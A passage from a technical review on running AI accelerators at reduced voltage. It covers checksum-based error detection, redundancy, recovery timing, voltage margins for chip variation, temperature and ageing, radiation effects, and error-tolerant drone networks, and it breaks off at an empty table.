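Their solution is to skip one product instead of pausing. Suppose a column of four units adds the products 12, 30, −5 and 8, for a total of 45. If the second unit's running total is late, its shadow register catches the correct value, 42, half a clock cycle later. The third unit passes 42 along without adding its −5, and the column ends at 50. The total is off by 5, and such errors are usually small because most weights are small. An uncaught timing fault in one of the highest bits could have changed the total by thousands or more.

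With this method, more than a tenth of the operations could be late before accuracy suffered. Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of 34% to 57% on four networks, with less than one percentage point of accuracy lost. These results come from simulations of a 45-nanometre chip. Part of the gain depends on setting a separate voltage for each layer, which the FPGA voltage controller described earlier is too slow to do.

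Estimates of the overhead vary. Zhang and colleagues needed shadow registers for only 14 of the 40 registers in each unit, which increased power by 3.35%. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (Sakib, Safarpour and colleagues, 2026) cites about 30% extra chip area for earlier arrays of this kind. A more basic obstacle is that adding shadow registers requires changing the circuit, which a company that buys a ready-made accelerator usually can't do.

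Other designs try to prevent late signals instead of catching them. *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (2026) describes a design that predicts which operations will be slow and gives the units running them extra clock cycles. It also describes an earlier design, GreenTPU, that learns which sequences of inputs tend to cause errors and briefly raises the voltage of the affected rows. Most FPGAs could not raise the voltage of individual rows this way because all their logic shares a single voltage rail.

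### Checking a whole layer with one sum

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, needs no special registers. It uses the fact that matrix multiplication preserves sums. In the following example, a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3, and two outputs:

| | First output | Second output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the input 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Weights for the input 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
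| Correct result | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Result with one fault | 25 | 14 | 39 |

The first output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17, and the second is 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. They add up to 31, which matches the total calculated from the row sums, 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If a single wrong bit turns 17 into 25, the outputs add up to 39 instead, and the mismatch reveals the error.

A second checksum can show which output is wrong. It multiplies the first output by 1 and the second by 2 before adding them. The correct result is 17 + 28 = 45. Applying the same weights to the rows makes each row sum to 9, which also predicts 2 × 9 + 3 × 9 = 45. With the fault, the weighted sum is 25 + 28 = 53. Both checksums are 8 too high, so the error must be in the first output, which was multiplied by 1. Subtracting 8 from it restores the 17. If the second output had been 8 too high, the weighted sum would have been 16 too high.

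The row sums depend only on the weights, so a designer can calculate them before the accelerator is switched on. In operation, a layer with *N* outputs then needs about one extra multiplication for every *N* it already does. For the whole digit-reading network, a single checksum per layer adds 2,704 multiplications to the original 1.49 million, or 0.2%. The overhead is higher in layers with fewer outputs, and is 10% in the last layer, which has ten.

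Convolutional layers have the same property. Applying the sum of all the filters to the picture gives the same result as applying each filter separately and adding the outputs.

Integer arithmetic makes the check exact. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, so a floating-point check has to ignore small differences and can miss small errors. An FPGA accelerator that uses 8-bit integers avoids this problem if it compares the full sums before rounding them to eight bits.

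### Checksums on real hardware

The best-documented test on a neural network used a graphics processor instead of an FPGA. In *Shavette*, Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) implemented two image classifiers, LeNet and VGG-16, with a checksum for every convolutional and fully connected layer. They ran the classifiers on an undervolted AMD RX 5600 XT while a CPU at its normal voltage checked the results. If a checksum failed, the CPU rejected the prediction, adjusted the voltage or the clock, and repeated the inference.

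For VGG-16, the reported energy savings are 18% to 25%, depending on the clock speed, with no loss of accuracy. These figures seem slightly high, since multiplying the listed power by the listed running times gives a net saving of roughly 15% to 20%. The checks added about 3.5% to the running time for VGG-16 and 7% for LeNet, a much smaller network.

The first errors appeared well above the crash voltage, and the multipliers failed long before the control path. This order matters because a checksum can signal an error to the controller only if the arithmetic goes wrong while the rest of the chip still works.

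On an FPGA the warning margin can be much thinner. In the radio-receiver experiment on the ZC702, the gap between the first detected error and the crash shrank from 77 mV at 100 MHz to 13 mV at 25 MHz. At 25 MHz, a controller that lowers the voltage in 10 mV steps would have room for only one step. *Shavette* suggests running the control path at a slightly higher voltage so that the multipliers always fail first, but a chip with one logic rail doesn't allow this.

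Rinkinen and colleagues used checksums to catch errors in the receiver, adding 3% to 7% to the running time in most configurations. The overhead jumped when a matrix exactly filled the accelerator's 16 × 16 array, because the checksum added a seventeenth row, which needed another pass made up mostly of zeros. Designers of neural-network accelerators face the same problem whenever a layer exactly fits the hardware.

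The receiver's 36% power saving also applies only to the programmable logic. It is not a net saving for the whole system because it excludes the board's ARM processor, which has its own supply and prepared and compared the checksums.

Close to the first-fault voltage, the checks missed some small errors because they looked like floating-point rounding. The team found them by comparing the accelerator's outputs with results from the ARM processor, and none affected the received data. At 0.80 V, where the receiver no longer worked properly, the checks caught every error because large errors were easy to distinguish from rounding.

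Sakib and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated three other methods of separating the users' signals. Near the voltage where failures began, some errors escaped the checksums but raised the number of wrong bits by only 0.7% to 1.4%. At lower voltages, the checksums caught nearly all errors. Their estimate of a 70% saving in dynamic energy deserves less weight because it is based on generic transistors that match no particular manufacturing process, and because they extrapolated the error rates for 11 of the multiplier's 16 output bits from the lowest five.

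Two groups built checksums into the hardware of FPGA accelerators. *SCISSORS* (2025) adds them to an array of multipliers on a Zynq chip and reports nearly twice the energy efficiency. The checks also catch errors from undervolted on-chip memory. Their overhead is 11% for a 32 × 32 array and 8% for a 64 × 64 one. Doubling the width should halve the overhead from the extra checksum row or column, so much of the total must come from other circuits, perhaps those that compare the sums.

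*Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection* uses the same idea to raise the clock speed of an accelerator on a ZC706 board, increasing throughput by up to 60% with a negligible increase in area. *Algorithm Level Error Detection in Low Voltage Systolic Array* is the source of the tenfold gain sometimes quoted for this approach. That figure comes from simulated 90-nanometre transistors, although the work also included tests on an undervolted FPGA.

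By the V² rule, doubling the efficiency requires lowering the voltage to about 30% below nominal, which is just within the ZCU102's 33% guardband. The checksums may therefore mainly help a system find the end of its guardband safely, and these results don't show that an accelerator can work far below it.

### What a matching checksum can hide

A checksum tests whether two calculations agree, so it misses a fault that gives both the same wrong number. Suppose a memory fault changes the second input in the example from 3 to 2. The outputs become 12 and 12, which add up to 24, and the row sums also predict 2 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 24, so the check passes. This gap is serious because faults in stored activations do more damage than faults in weights in most of the fixed-point experiments described earlier. One remedy is to sum the activations before storing them and check that sum after reading them back.

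The check catches a faulty weight if the row sums were calculated beforehand from the correct weights, but not if the accelerator calculates them from the faulty memory. If the weight 4 reads as 0, the outputs are 17 and 6, with a total of 23. The correct row sums still give an expected total of 31, so the error shows. Row sums calculated from the faulty memory are 1 and 7, which give an expected total of 23, so the check misses the error.

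Errors can also cancel. If one fault raises the first output from 17 to 25 and another lowers the second from 14 to 6, the total is still 31. Such a match is plausible because timing faults tend to affect the same few high bits in many multipliers. The weighted checksum catches this case, because 25 + 12 is 37 instead of 45, but some combinations of three or more errors leave both sums unchanged.

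Control faults are harder to catch. If a counter stops one row early for both the outputs and the checksum, only the first input is used. The outputs are then 2 and 8, which add up to the checksum's prediction of 2 × 5 = 10, so the check passes. A processor that calculated the expected sum separately would detect this error. It would not detect that the accelerator had processed the previous camera image by mistake, because the arithmetic on that image is correct. A frame number sent with the data could reveal that.

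Sums can't be used to check the non-linear steps between layers, because these steps change the total even when there is no fault. For example, replacing negative values with zero turns −4 and 9 into 0 and 9, which changes the total from 5 to 9. The *Shavette* software therefore calculates these steps twice. This adds little work in an image classifier, where they make up only a few per cent of the total. It would probably add more in a transformer, which has more such steps.

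### Two or three copies

Duplicating the accelerator avoids most of these gaps. If two copies give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and with a third copy, a majority vote can correct the answer.

Redundancy uses up much or all of the energy that undervolting saves. In *Emulated Integrity Replica*, Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) measured two-copy versions of 11 small circuits on a Zynq-7000 chip. Average power rose 94%, from 2.98 to 5.79 W, though the paper prints the increase as 89.1%. On the ZCU102, processing one image at 570 mV uses 38% of the energy it uses at the rated voltage. Two copies would use about 76%, and three about 114%, which is more than a single accelerator at the rated voltage. Triple redundancy may be worth having for other reasons, such as protection against radiation, but the two extra copies would use more energy than undervolting saves.

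Copies on the same supply rail may also fail together, because a voltage dip slows them all at once. If they have the same layout and process the same image in step, they may all be adding 1 to 127 during the dip, and all store 64 instead of 128. Comparing their outputs would then not reveal the error. The Utah State experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since its multipliers repeatedly produced the same one or two wrong values.

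Because of manufacturing differences, one copy of a duplicated accelerator will often fail first. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often the copies produce the same wrong answer on an undervolted FPGA. Until someone does, a designer can't multiply the copies' individual error rates to estimate the chance that they fail together.

Making the copies different reduces the risk, so Rinkinen and colleagues wrote two different programs for the repeated steps. A copy on a separate power supply is even safer. Malik and colleagues use the ordinary processor on the same chip to run a software model of the accelerator and compare results at selected points.

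The processor is too slow to check every multiplication. In one test layer, the FPGA finished 4,096 multiplications in 44 microseconds, while the processor could verify only 311 in that time. The team therefore checks the 30% with the largest products, which takes about 170 microseconds. In simulated fault tests on LeNet-5, this subset included every multiplication whose failure changed the answer. Another network would need its own analysis.

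### When does repeating the work pay?

The simplest response to a failed check is to repeat the calculation. Repeating it at the same voltage doesn't help with weak memory cells and may not help with multipliers. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* argues that a slow carry chain in a regular array of multipliers causes persistent errors, whereas a general-purpose processor might use its slowest paths only rarely. The second attempt therefore needs a higher voltage or a slower clock.

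The ZCU102 figures give a rough idea of when this saves energy. If checking adds 4%, an image at 570 mV takes 39.5% of the energy it would take at the rated voltage. At 540 mV and full speed, it takes 28%, but each image that fails the check needs another 39.5% for a second attempt at 570 mV. Starting at 540 mV therefore uses less energy than starting at 570 mV only if fewer than about 29% of the images fail. But the network's accuracy at 540 mV was no better than chance, so almost every image would fail and the total per image would be about 68%.

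These two cases are close together because each image takes so many operations. If a network needs eight billion operations per image, a fault rate of one in ten billion operations affects more than half the images. A strict checksum rejects all of these, including those for which the network would have given the right answer despite the error.

A more lenient check would reject fewer results. Malik and colleagues cite ApproxABFT, a method that ignores mismatches below a certain size and reduces the overhead of the checks by 43%. But the designer then relies again on the network's tolerance for errors, which is uncertain for rare classes and unlucky images. It seems better to treat a failed checksum as a sign that the voltage is too low, raise it, and accept a slightly smaller energy saving.

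### Repairing a damaged circuit

If a bit in configuration memory is wrong, the FPGA has to load the correct configuration again. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for faults caused by radiation.

Before an accelerator column starts work, a separate accumulator adds up its weights. The system then sends two test inputs through the column. An input of all ones should produce the same sum. An input of all minus ones, with 1 subtracted from the result, should produce that sum with every bit flipped. For the weights 1 and 5, the two results are 6 (00000110) and −7 (11111001). Each wire therefore has to carry both a 0 and a 1, which exposes wires stuck at one value. The test also includes an input of all zeros. It takes three extra clock cycles per matrix multiplication, and the added circuits increase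 the accelerator's area by 0.31%.

The results also help the system distinguish a passing error from a damaged circuit. After a passing error, it reloads the weights and repeats the calculation. If the circuit is damaged, it reloads the accelerator's configuration while the processor keeps its place in the program.

This test could miss low-voltage faults because it multiplies only by 1, −1 and 0. The overclocked Utah State array still multiplied correctly by ones and zeros when other inputs produced errors, so an undervolted column could pass the test and then fail on the real image. Reloading the column would not help either, because the reloaded circuit would have the same slow paths.

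Reloading only part of the chip saves a great deal of time. On one of the boards that Cora and colleagues used, a full reload takes 13 seconds, and their method shortens the interruption by a factor of up to 900. In *Never-Stopping Inference*, Vacca, Cora and Sterpone (2026) repair one column at a time while the healthy columns take over its work. On a ZCU102, they reloaded a column of 22 multipliers in about 1.2 milliseconds, compared with almost 22 milliseconds for the whole array. They report an improvement of three orders of magnitude in their abstract, but these measurements show a factor of about 18.

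### Can recovery meet a deadline?

A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. The following table compares this limit with the published recovery times. The times for raising the voltage and reloading the circuit don't include the time to repeat the calculation.

| Response | Time | Faults it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the supply voltage | 2.3 ms | Late signals, weak memory cells |
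| Reload one column | 1.2 ms | Damaged configuration in that column |
| Reload the whole array | 22 ms | Damaged configuration in the array |
| Rebuild the state in software (*Emulated Integrity Replica*) | About 108 ms | Temporary faults in logic |
| Reload the whole FPGA | 13 s | Any damaged configuration |

Suppose a network takes 20 milliseconds per image. If the system finds an error only at the end, raises the voltage and starts again, it needs 20 + 2.3 + 20 = 42.3 milliseconds and misses the deadline. The graphics-processor software finds errors only at the end, because it returns all its checksums together with the prediction. A full repeat meets the deadline only if the network takes less than about 15 milliseconds per image.

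Checking each layer as soon as it finishes makes recovery much faster. If the network has 50 layers that take equal time, repeating one takes 0.4 milliseconds, and the image is ready after 22.7 milliseconds. The repeated layer and the later ones run at the higher voltage, so further repeats should be unnecessary. The accelerator has to keep each layer's inputs until the check is complete, which takes extra memory. The method also depends on the higher voltage being fault-free, which the controller can't verify while the image is waiting.

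The 108 milliseconds for *Emulated Integrity Replica* is the sum of its four published stages: saving the state, comparing it, finding the fault and writing back the corrected values. Malik and colleagues describe the interruption as "only a few milliseconds", which fits only the last stage (5.7 milliseconds). A car at 108 km/h travels more than three metres in 108 milliseconds. The team also assumed that faults are rare and temporary, which would not hold for an undervolted chip with weak memory cells. They tested the system by flipping bits in a saved copy of the accelerator's state, not in the running hardware.

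If there is no time to repeat the work, the system can still discard the result. A program that tracks objects from one image to the next can usually bridge a single missing frame, during which the same car moves one metre. A discarded frame is much easier to handle than a result that looks normal but contains a false obstacle or omits a pedestrian. But a bad memory cell also affects the next frame, so the controller has to raise the voltage immediately and reload the weights, or the vehicle will soon be relying on images that are too old to use.

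## Does a voltage that is safe on the bench stay safe in the field?

A V_min measured in a laboratory holds for one board running one workload at one temperature, early in the chip's life. Changing any of these conditions can shift it by tens of millivolts, and on the ZCU102 only about 30 mV separates unchanged accuracy from random guessing. A product therefore has to run with a margin above the measured V_min, which reduces the energy saving.

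### Variation between chips

Salami and colleagues found that V_min differed by 31 mV and the crash voltage by 18 mV across three identical ZCU102 boards. The published average and spread would fit V_min values of 555, 570 and 586 mV. If those were the values, a fixed setting of 570 mV would leave the first board 15 mV above its V_min and the third about halfway to random guessing. At 555 mV, the first board would still classify normally, but the third would be classifying at random or no longer responding.

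Three boards are also a very small sample. If V_min follows a bell curve, a spread of 31 mV among three boards suggests a standard deviation of about 18 mV. The worst of 1,000 boards would then need about 60 mV more than the average one. The true standard deviation could easily be half or twice that estimate.

Memory faults also vary between boards of the same model. Salami and colleagues found 4.1 times as many BRAM faults per megabit on one of the two KC705 boards as on the other at the same voltage. Papadimitriou and colleagues list fault-free voltage reductions of 38.5% to 42.8% for this model, presumably one figure for each board. From a nominal 1 V, the two boards' lowest fault-free voltages would then differ by about 43 mV.

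Chips of the same speed grade don't necessarily run equally fast. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of 298 Xilinx chips of one model and speed grade that control a particle accelerator. Identical test circuits ran at frequencies from 270 to 400 MHz. Part of this spread comes from where each circuit sat on the chip, but a speed grade guarantees only a minimum speed, so some chips can be much faster than others of the same grade.

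*Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, describes a replacement board that had already worked elsewhere but was 11% slower than the board it replaced. With the illustrative constants used earlier for the alpha-power law, a chip that much slower needs about 30 mV more at 0.57 V. A routine repair could therefore make a safe voltage setting unusable unless someone measures V_min again.

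### Why cold is the worrying case

The ZCU102 experiment covered only 34 to 52 °C, the range the team could reach by changing the fan speed. Below V_min, GoogleNet was more accurate on a warmer board. At 50 °C, it lost almost no accuracy at 565 mV, 5 mV below the usual V_min. Going from 34 to 52 °C increased power use by only 0.46% at 850 mV and 0.15% at 650 mV.

Heat makes a transistor's silicon crystal vibrate more, which impedes the current, but it also lowers the threshold voltage V_t, which lets more current through. At a high supply voltage, a small change in V_t makes little difference, and the effect of the vibration can dominate. At a supply voltage close to V_t, the drop in V_t dominates, so the chip gets faster as it warms and slower as it cools. Engineers call this inverse temperature dependence.

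We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that V_t rises by 1 mV for each degree of cooling and that the current is otherwise inversely proportional to absolute temperature. With the earlier constants, cooling the chip from 35 to −40 °C makes it about 7% faster at 0.85 V but 30% slower at 0.57 V. Making up for that slowdown takes about 43 mV of extra supply voltage.

The 43 mV estimate is probably too high. The same formula gives a 12 mV drop in V_min between 34 and 52 °C, but the drop appears to be about 5 mV in the experiment. Even half of 43 mV would still take up most of the critical region. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this accelerator below freezing.

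The measurements for memory cover a wider temperature range, though also on the warm side. In a heat chamber, warming the VC707 by 30 °C cut its BRAM faults by more than a factor of three. If that trend continued down to −40 °C, the fault rate there would be about 27 times the rate at 50 °C, which is roughly the effect of lowering the voltage by another 20 mV.

The boards also responded differently to heat. At 50 °C the VC707 had 156% more faults than one of the KC705s, but at 80 °C it had 11.6% fewer. So a manufacturer can't test every board at one temperature and add the same correction to all of them.

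The chips in a car left outside overnight, or in an aircraft parked in winter, start at the outside temperature. An undervolted chip also warms up more slowly because it produces less heat. The first minutes after a cold start are therefore harder for it than the conditions a test in a heated laboratory is likely to include. One simple precaution is to start at the rated voltage and lower it only after the chip's temperature sensor shows a value that the tests covered.

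### Ageing

The accelerator chips had been in use for seven years when Lanzieri and colleagues first measured them. Their test circuit was a ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop so that the signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its frequency is

f = 1 / (2 × n × t_p)

where n is the number of inverters and t_p the delay of each. Five inverters with a delay of 0.3 nanoseconds each, for example, oscillate at 333 MHz. If the transistors slow down, so does the oscillator.

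At most positions on the chip, the used FPGAs were 3% to 5% slower than seven spares that had never left storage. No one had measured the used chips when they were new, so some of that difference may have been there from the start. Radiation in the tunnel may have added to it, since chips with higher doses tended to be slower. The most heavily irradiated quarter didn't fully follow that trend, however.

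Over a further 280 days, the median chip slowed by only 0.064%. At that rate, it would slow by less than 0.6% in seven years, well below the earlier figure. Both figures can be right because transistors age fastest when they are new. In a common model of the main ageing process, the total slowdown grows with about the sixth root of time. A chip that slowed by 4% in its first seven years would then slow by another 0.07% in the next 280 days, close to the measured value.

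Newer chips may age better. Sobas and Marc (2023), in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*, ran nine FPGAs for 8,000 hours at up to 115 °C and up to 1.3 times the nominal voltage. None of their 5,103 ring oscillators slowed by more than 1%. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) adds that these chips withstood constant stress better than comparable 28-nanometre ones. The ZCU102 also uses a 16-nanometre chip, so the 16-nanometre result is more relevant to it, though the test lasted only eleven months.

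The same amount of ageing slows a circuit more at low voltage. Ageing mainly raises V_t, and with the constants used above, an increase of 18 mV slows a circuit by 5% at 0.85 V and by 12% at 0.57 V. An engineer who tracks ageing with a sensor at the rated voltage would therefore underestimate the slowdown at the lower voltage. Compensating for it at 0.57 V takes about 25 mV of extra supply voltage. However, a lower voltage should slow the ageing itself, because weaker electric fields do less damage to the transistors.

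Ageing also depends on how the chip has been used. Over six months, more than 90% of the oscillators slowed down but a few sped up, possibly because new firmware had moved busy circuits away and given those areas time to recover. A critical path in a busy part of the chip may therefore age faster than the average.

### Sudden voltage dips

Papadimitriou and colleagues used an oscilloscope built into a 16-nanometre, 32-core processor to measure the voltage dips caused by sudden surges of current. The dips reached 55 to 65 mV with all cores busy, and were mostly 45 to 55 mV with only 16 cores busy, all close together.

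For one group of graphics cards, the same survey attributes about 0.07 V of the voltage margin to manufacturing differences, 0.02 V to temperature and 0.1 V to voltage noise, which is more than the other two combined. These cards run at a nominal 1.09 V and have a different power supply from an FPGA, so the figures can't be applied directly to one.

The V_min measured on the ZCU102 accounts for the voltage dips that the five image classifiers caused during the test, but not for dips caused by other patterns of current draw. For example, an accelerator that waits for a camera switches from idle to full activity with every frame. Another circuit on the same rail, such as a video encoder, may start at the same moment.

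Designers can make the voltage dips smaller by staggering when work starts. In simulations of graphics processors, a scheme that predicts dips and delays some of the work reduced the worst dip by 31%. An FPGA designer could start the three DPUs a few cycles apart, though there seems to be no published test of this at reduced voltage.

### Does low voltage make radiation errors more likely?

Lowering a chip's voltage makes radiation more likely to flip its stored bits, even at voltages that cause no timing faults. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and occasionally one releases enough charge inside a chip to flip a bit. A memory cell at a lower voltage holds less charge, so a smaller disturbance can flip it. *The impact of new technology on soft error rates* describes neutron-beam tests by Oracle between 1.2 and 0.5 V, in which errors increased significantly as the voltage fell.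 In neutron tests on FPGAs, ageing and reduced voltage have at least doubled the rate of flipped bits.

The most detailed test used a server processor. In *Impact of Voltage Scaling on Soft Errors Susceptibility of Multicore Server CPUs*, Agiakatsikas, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) put an eight-core, 28-nanometre chip in a neutron beam for more than 64 hours and lowered its voltage, but only to levels at which it normally works without errors. Bit flips in its memories increased by up to 40.4%. The estimated rate of silent errors rose 16-fold, and that of all failures 6.6-fold. Changing the clock speed made no noticeable difference.

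The processor's caches detect or correct most bit flips, so silent errors probably come largely from less protected parts of the chip, which would explain why they increased so much more than flips did. Silent errors are also rarer than flips, even in a beam, so the factor of 16 for silent errors is less certain than the 40% for flips.

Engineers state such rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours. At sea level in New York, about 13 energetic neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. Agiakatsikas and colleagues cite a sensitivity of around 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit for 28-nanometre memory. A chip with 32 megabits would then average about 420 bit flips per billion hours, or one every 270 years. A fleet of 100,000 such chips running continuously would have about seven flips a week, or ten if the rate were 40% higher. Most would do no harm. At cruising altitude,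 the neutron rate is a few hundred times higher.

Low voltage also weakens the protection against these flips. The error-correcting code in BRAM can repair only one bit per word. If a word already has an error from a weak cell, the code can't correct it once a neutron flips another bit. On the VC707 at 0.54 V, up to 3.6% of all words have a weak cell.

One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated damage to networks with 8-bit weights, assuming that a third of strikes do this. In their simulations, the usual error-correcting code let a network run 1.62 times as long before its typical error grew by 5%, but only 1.07 times as long before it grew by 50%. Their own method, which trains the network so that software can estimate damaged values from undamaged ones, roughly doubled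 the time in both cases.

Bit flips caused by radiation would do the most harm in an FPGA's configuration memory, if the lowered rail supplies it. Raising the voltage reduces new flips but can't prevent them all. A system that needs radiation protection at its rated voltage will need at least as much when undervolted.

### Adjusting the voltage in operation

Since most of these effects change over time, a controller can save energy by adjusting the voltage as they change instead of always allowing for the worst case. The methods differ mainly in how the controller determines the remaining margin.

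A delay sensor measures how fast the transistors currently are. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trace its use on commercial FPGAs to a 2005 controller that adjusted the supply voltage as the measured delay changed with temperature. A later version measures the slack of the design's own paths, which is more reliable than using a separate sensor but requires extra logic and clock signals. Each chip in the particle accelerator now has eight ring oscillators, which run alongside the normal application every two hours. Lanzieri and colleagues used the readings to forecast the oscillators' frequency 60 days ahead, with errors as low as 0.002%. But each reading takes half a second, so these sensors can track ageing but are too slow to catch a dip that ends within a microsecond.

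With a calibration table, the controller doesn't need to measure delay during operation. The manufacturer tests each chip at several temperatures and stores the lowest safe voltage at each one, and the controller looks up the voltage for the current temperature. This handles differences between chips well, but every chip needs time in a climate chamber, and the stored voltages become outdated as the chip ages or if the circuit is changed.

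Intel's Itanium processor can use its own cache lines much as the MATIC chip uses canary cells, without special hardware. A calibration run finds the weakest lines, and a controller then repeatedly writes and reads them to check whether any errors had to be corrected. In one experiment, this lowered the voltage by 18% on average and saved 33% of the power. On a ZCU102, however, BRAM canaries would do little to protect the multipliers, because memory and logic have separate supplies. The logic would need its own canary, such as a copy of the critical path with a little extra delay.

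Finally, a controller can count the errors that error-correcting memory or checksums detect in the actual workload, and raise the voltage when the count goes up. This measures errors directly, but it gives no warning before the first one. A hang may also follow if the voltage drops slightly further, by an estimated 20 mV in the graph classifier that Tahmasivand and colleagues tested.

### How fast can the voltage change?

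All of these methods need a way to change the supply voltage. VolTune, which Ben Ahmed and colleagues released in March 2026, does this from inside the FPGA. Its hardware version lowers a rail from 1.0 to 0.5 V in 2.3 milliseconds, including settling time, and smaller steps are faster. It adds 15 mW, and the team reports power and resource overheads of under 2%, but by their detailed figures it occupies 3.5% of the chip's slices, the small groups into which the logic is divided. A software version is easier to modify but takes up more than half of the block RAM, much of which an AI accelerator would probably need.

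VolTune tested a data link rather than AI inference, but its result fits the pattern on the ZCU102. Power fell by 29.3%, and 28.4 percentage points of that saving came before errors appeared.

At 333 MHz, 2.3 milliseconds is about 770,000 clock cycles. In that time, the three DPUs on the ZCU102 can perform up to 9.4 billion operations, more than many image classifiers need to process an image. The computation that triggered the voltage increase is therefore likely to finish before the voltage has risen, so voltage control can protect only later images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues state that VolTune is not meant to counter fast dips.

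Changing the clock is much quicker than changing the voltage. IBM's POWER7 processor does both. When a sensor detects that signals are arriving with too little time to spare, a fast circuit immediately stretches the clock, and a slower one raises the voltage if the average clock speed stays too low. An undervolted FPGA accelerator would probably need a similar arrangement, or enough permanent margin to cover the largest voltage dip.

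The voltage controller can also add risk. Before VolTune lowers a voltage, it lowers the regulator's undervoltage fault limits, because the regulator would otherwise treat the new setting as a failure. A software bug could then set a voltage far too low without triggering the board's usual protection. VolTune leaves users to define safe limits for each rail.

### An example of a margin budget

The following table adds the effects described above to the V_min of the ZCU102, for a machine that must start at −40 °C and work for seven years. It compares one fixed voltage for every board, a fixed voltage the manufacturer determines for each board, and a voltage a controller keeps adjusting. All voltages are in millivolts.

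| | Same for all boards | Set for each board | Adjusted in operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_min | 570 | 570 | 570 | Measured average of three boards |
| Step size of the test | 5 | 5 | 5 | Taken from the experiment |
| Masked faults above V_min | 20 | 20 | 20 | Assumed, from BRAM on older boards |
| Variation between chips | 60 | 0 | 0 | Extrapolated from three boards |
| Cold start | 40 | 40 | 0 | Calculated with assumed constants |
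| Ageing | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5% slowdown on older chips, converted with assumed constants |
| Dips larger than in the test | 30 | 30 | 30 | Assumed |
| Regulator tolerance | 25 | 25 | 25 | Assumed, from AMD's range for Versal |
| **Operating voltage** | **775** | **715** | **650** | |
| Dynamic power saved | 17% | 29% | 42% | V² rule, compared with 850 mV |

At the bare V_min, the same rule saves 55%. Setting the voltage for each board keeps about half of that saving, and using one voltage for all boards keeps less than a third. The last column is optimistic because it assumes the controller follows temperature and ageing perfectly.

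Adding up the worst cases is reasonable because they can coincide, though they rarely do. An old vehicle sometimes starts on a very cold morning, and cold and ageing both raise V_t. The assumed values could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a designer would have to replace each with a measurement on the actual circuit.

The result for individually tested boards is only 5 mV below the 0.72 V that AMD permits for its -2LE and -1LI grades. If these assumptions are roughly right, a company could buy one of those grades and save almost as much power without testing every board, as long as its design works at the lower clock speeds AMD specifies for that voltage.

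## What happens to drones and robots whose computers make low-voltage errors?

A drone or robot acts on its network's output, and the action changes what its sensors record next. A computing error can therefore push the machine further off course with every step, or fade as later steps correct it. Errors can also make a task take longer, and the motors can easily use more energy in that extra time than the chip saved by running at low voltage. In simulations, moderate undervolting lowers the energy per task and deeper undervolting raises it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a physical machine with an undervolted FPGA.

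### How errors build up or fade

If a fault adds 1 mm of error to a robot arm's position at every step, always in the same direction, the arm is 200 mm off after 200 steps unless something corrects it. If the camera shows the deviation and the network removes a tenth of it at each step, the deviation levels off at about 10 mm, because the correction then equals the new error. In general, if each step adds an error d and removes a share k of the existing deviation, the deviation settles near d/k.

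Errors in random directions partly cancel. Without correction, 200 random errors of 1 mm typically add up to about 14 mm, the square root of 200. A bad memory cell is worse because it affects the same weight at every step and may keep causing errors in the same direction. The network that has to correct the deviation also contains the fault, so k may shrink as d grows.

### Training a drone to fly with wrong bits

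*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, simulated small drones that had to fly to a destination without hitting obstacles. It used the Unreal game engine for the scenery and the AirSim simulator for the flight physics. The main drone was a Crazyflie, which weighs 27 grams. Its network takes up 1.1 megabytes and chooses one of 25 actions at each step.

A drone flown by an ordinary network completed 88.4% of its flights with no wrong bits, 84.0% with 0.01% of bits wrong, 69.2% with 0.1% wrong, and 33% with 1% wrong.

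The drone learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For each action a in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the drone can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. Training moves this estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, max picks the best next action a′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. A second copy of the network calculates the target. Training updates this copy only occasionally, so the target doesn't change with every step.

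BERRY adds random bit errors during training, much as Stutz and colleagues did for image classifiers. But BERRY flips bits in the 8-bit weights of both copies of the network, so the errors affect the target as well as the estimate. A network trained this way completed 84.4% of flights when 0.1% of its bits were wrong, and 74.8% when 1% were wrong.

The error rates came from measurements of 14-nanometre memory test chips, and each result is an average over 500 fault maps. Wan and colleagues also tried the fault patterns of two real chips. On one, the faults lined up in columns and turned 0s into 1s more often than 1s into 0s. The Barcelona group had found the opposite bias in BRAM. The drone still completed 81.8% of its flights with 0.32% of the bits wrong.

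BERRY covers only memory faults. Its simulated chip slows its clock as the voltage falls, and the study assumes that the chip's logic keeps working. On the ZCU102, where the logic draws nearly all the power, the main problem would be signals that arrive late, which BERRY leaves out.

### Energy per operation and energy per flight

The table below shows some of the results for the trained network. V_min is the lowest fault-free voltage, about 0.70 V judging by the published savings. The last column divides the energy of a flight by the success rate, so it includes the energy spent on failed flights.

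| Voltage | Wrong bits | Energy per operation | Distance flown | Energy per flight | Success rate | Energy per successful flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
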